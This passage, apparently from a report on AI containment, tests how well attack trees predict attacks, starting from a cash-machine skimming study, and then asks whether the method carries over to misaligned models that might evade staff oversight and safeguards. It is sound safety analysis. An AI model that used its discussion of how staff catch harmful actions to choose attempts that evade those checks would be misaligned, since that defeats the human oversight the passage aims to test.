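The closest thing to a test of a tree's predictions is in the longer version of the cash-machine study. It concerns card skimming, in which criminals copy cards with a device attached to the machine. The experts put the probability of installing the device at 0.85, of cloning a card at 1, and of the countermeasures working at 0.68. The tree then gives:

0.85 × 1 × (1 − 0.68) = 0.272

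Past data and industry surveys suggested a figure of about 0.3. Fraile and colleagues took the small difference as a sign that the tree and its values were consistent with what they already knew.

This is a useful check for gross errors, but it isn't a prediction, because the experts already had the data and their procedure was to revise the tree or its values whenever the two figures were far apart. A match at one node also can't confirm the values below it. If criminals could install the device only 54.4% of the time and the countermeasures worked half the time, the result would still be 0.272.

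The study also doesn't give the period that the 0.3 probability covers. A 30% chance per year would justify very different spending from a 30% chance over the life of the machine.

A real test would have been feasible, because banking regulations require a record of every attack on a cash machine. Fraile and colleagues suggest using these records to validate trees. Suppose they had predicted that 27.2% of 300 similar machines, or about 82, would suffer skimming in the following year. If attacks on different machines were independent, fewer than about 67 cases or more than about 97 would have been good evidence against the prediction. Gangs often attack several machines, so the range should be somewhat wider, but a forecast that was wrong by half would still have been noticeable.

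Showing that the trees prevent attacks would be harder. It would require comparing organizations that use them with similar organizations that don't, but those that use them probably also take security more seriously in other ways. Companies are also reluctant to publish data about attacks, because it could damage their reputation or help other attackers.

The record doesn't show that the figures at a tree's root are wrong, but an AI developer can't cite it as evidence that such figures have usually been right. Fila and Wideł, two of the method's main developers, say that estimating success probabilities is very difficult, "if not impossible", and recommend using the trees alongside penetration tests and red teams.

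### What carries over to an AI model

The results about reading trees should carry over best to AI containment, because they depend on the reader rather than the attacker. A reviewer who confuses AND with OR will make the same mistake whether the tree describes a burglar or a coding agent. The check that exposed the combination of explosives and malware would work as well for a containment tree and requires no data about past attacks.

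A tree for a misaligned model will probably take as much work as the one for the cash machine, and may take more. The cash machine team had industry reports, an established taxonomy of attacks and a specialist in the subject. Nobody has comparable experience with misaligned models. The developer would also have to revise the tree's values, and perhaps its structure, for each new model. Criminals also invent new ways to attack cash machines, but an AI developer replaces the potential attacker itself with a more capable one every few months.

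The methods for estimating the numbers in these trees transfer poorly to AI models. Fila and Wideł recruited people who resembled their attacker, assuming they would judge the difficulty of each step as the attacker would. No group of people resembles a capable AI model, because models are better than people at some tasks and worse at others, and the pattern changes from one version to the next. A developer could ask another model for estimates, but would then need evidence that its answers were honest and accurate.

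Besides being sparse, incident data can combine how often attackers try with how often they succeed, as the 0.3 for card skimming does. A containment argument needs only the success rate, which even a complete record of AI incidents wouldn't give unless it included failed attempts. Leaving those out would make safeguards look worse than they are, while leaving out successful attempts that nobody noticed would make them look better.

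The evidence that attack trees help people find threats applies only partly to AI containment. Participants in the experiments looked for attacks that a person might carry out, which they could imagine because they are people themselves. A red team would probably also find more of a model's possible attacks with a tree than without one, but the experiments can't show whether it would find the attacks that only a more capable model would think of.

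A developer can at least write down a prediction before testing it, which the case studies didn't do. In the running example, the tree implies that staff will stop 85.5% of harmful actions on route 1. The developer could record this figure, run 100 realistic drills with new staged actions, and count how many the staff stop. A count below 79 or above 92 would be a reason to doubt the values of m and r, even if the developer had supported each of them with separate tests. The drills would be easy to repeat for every new model. But staff could still stop a much smaller share of harmful actions if a misaligned agent chose its own attempts.
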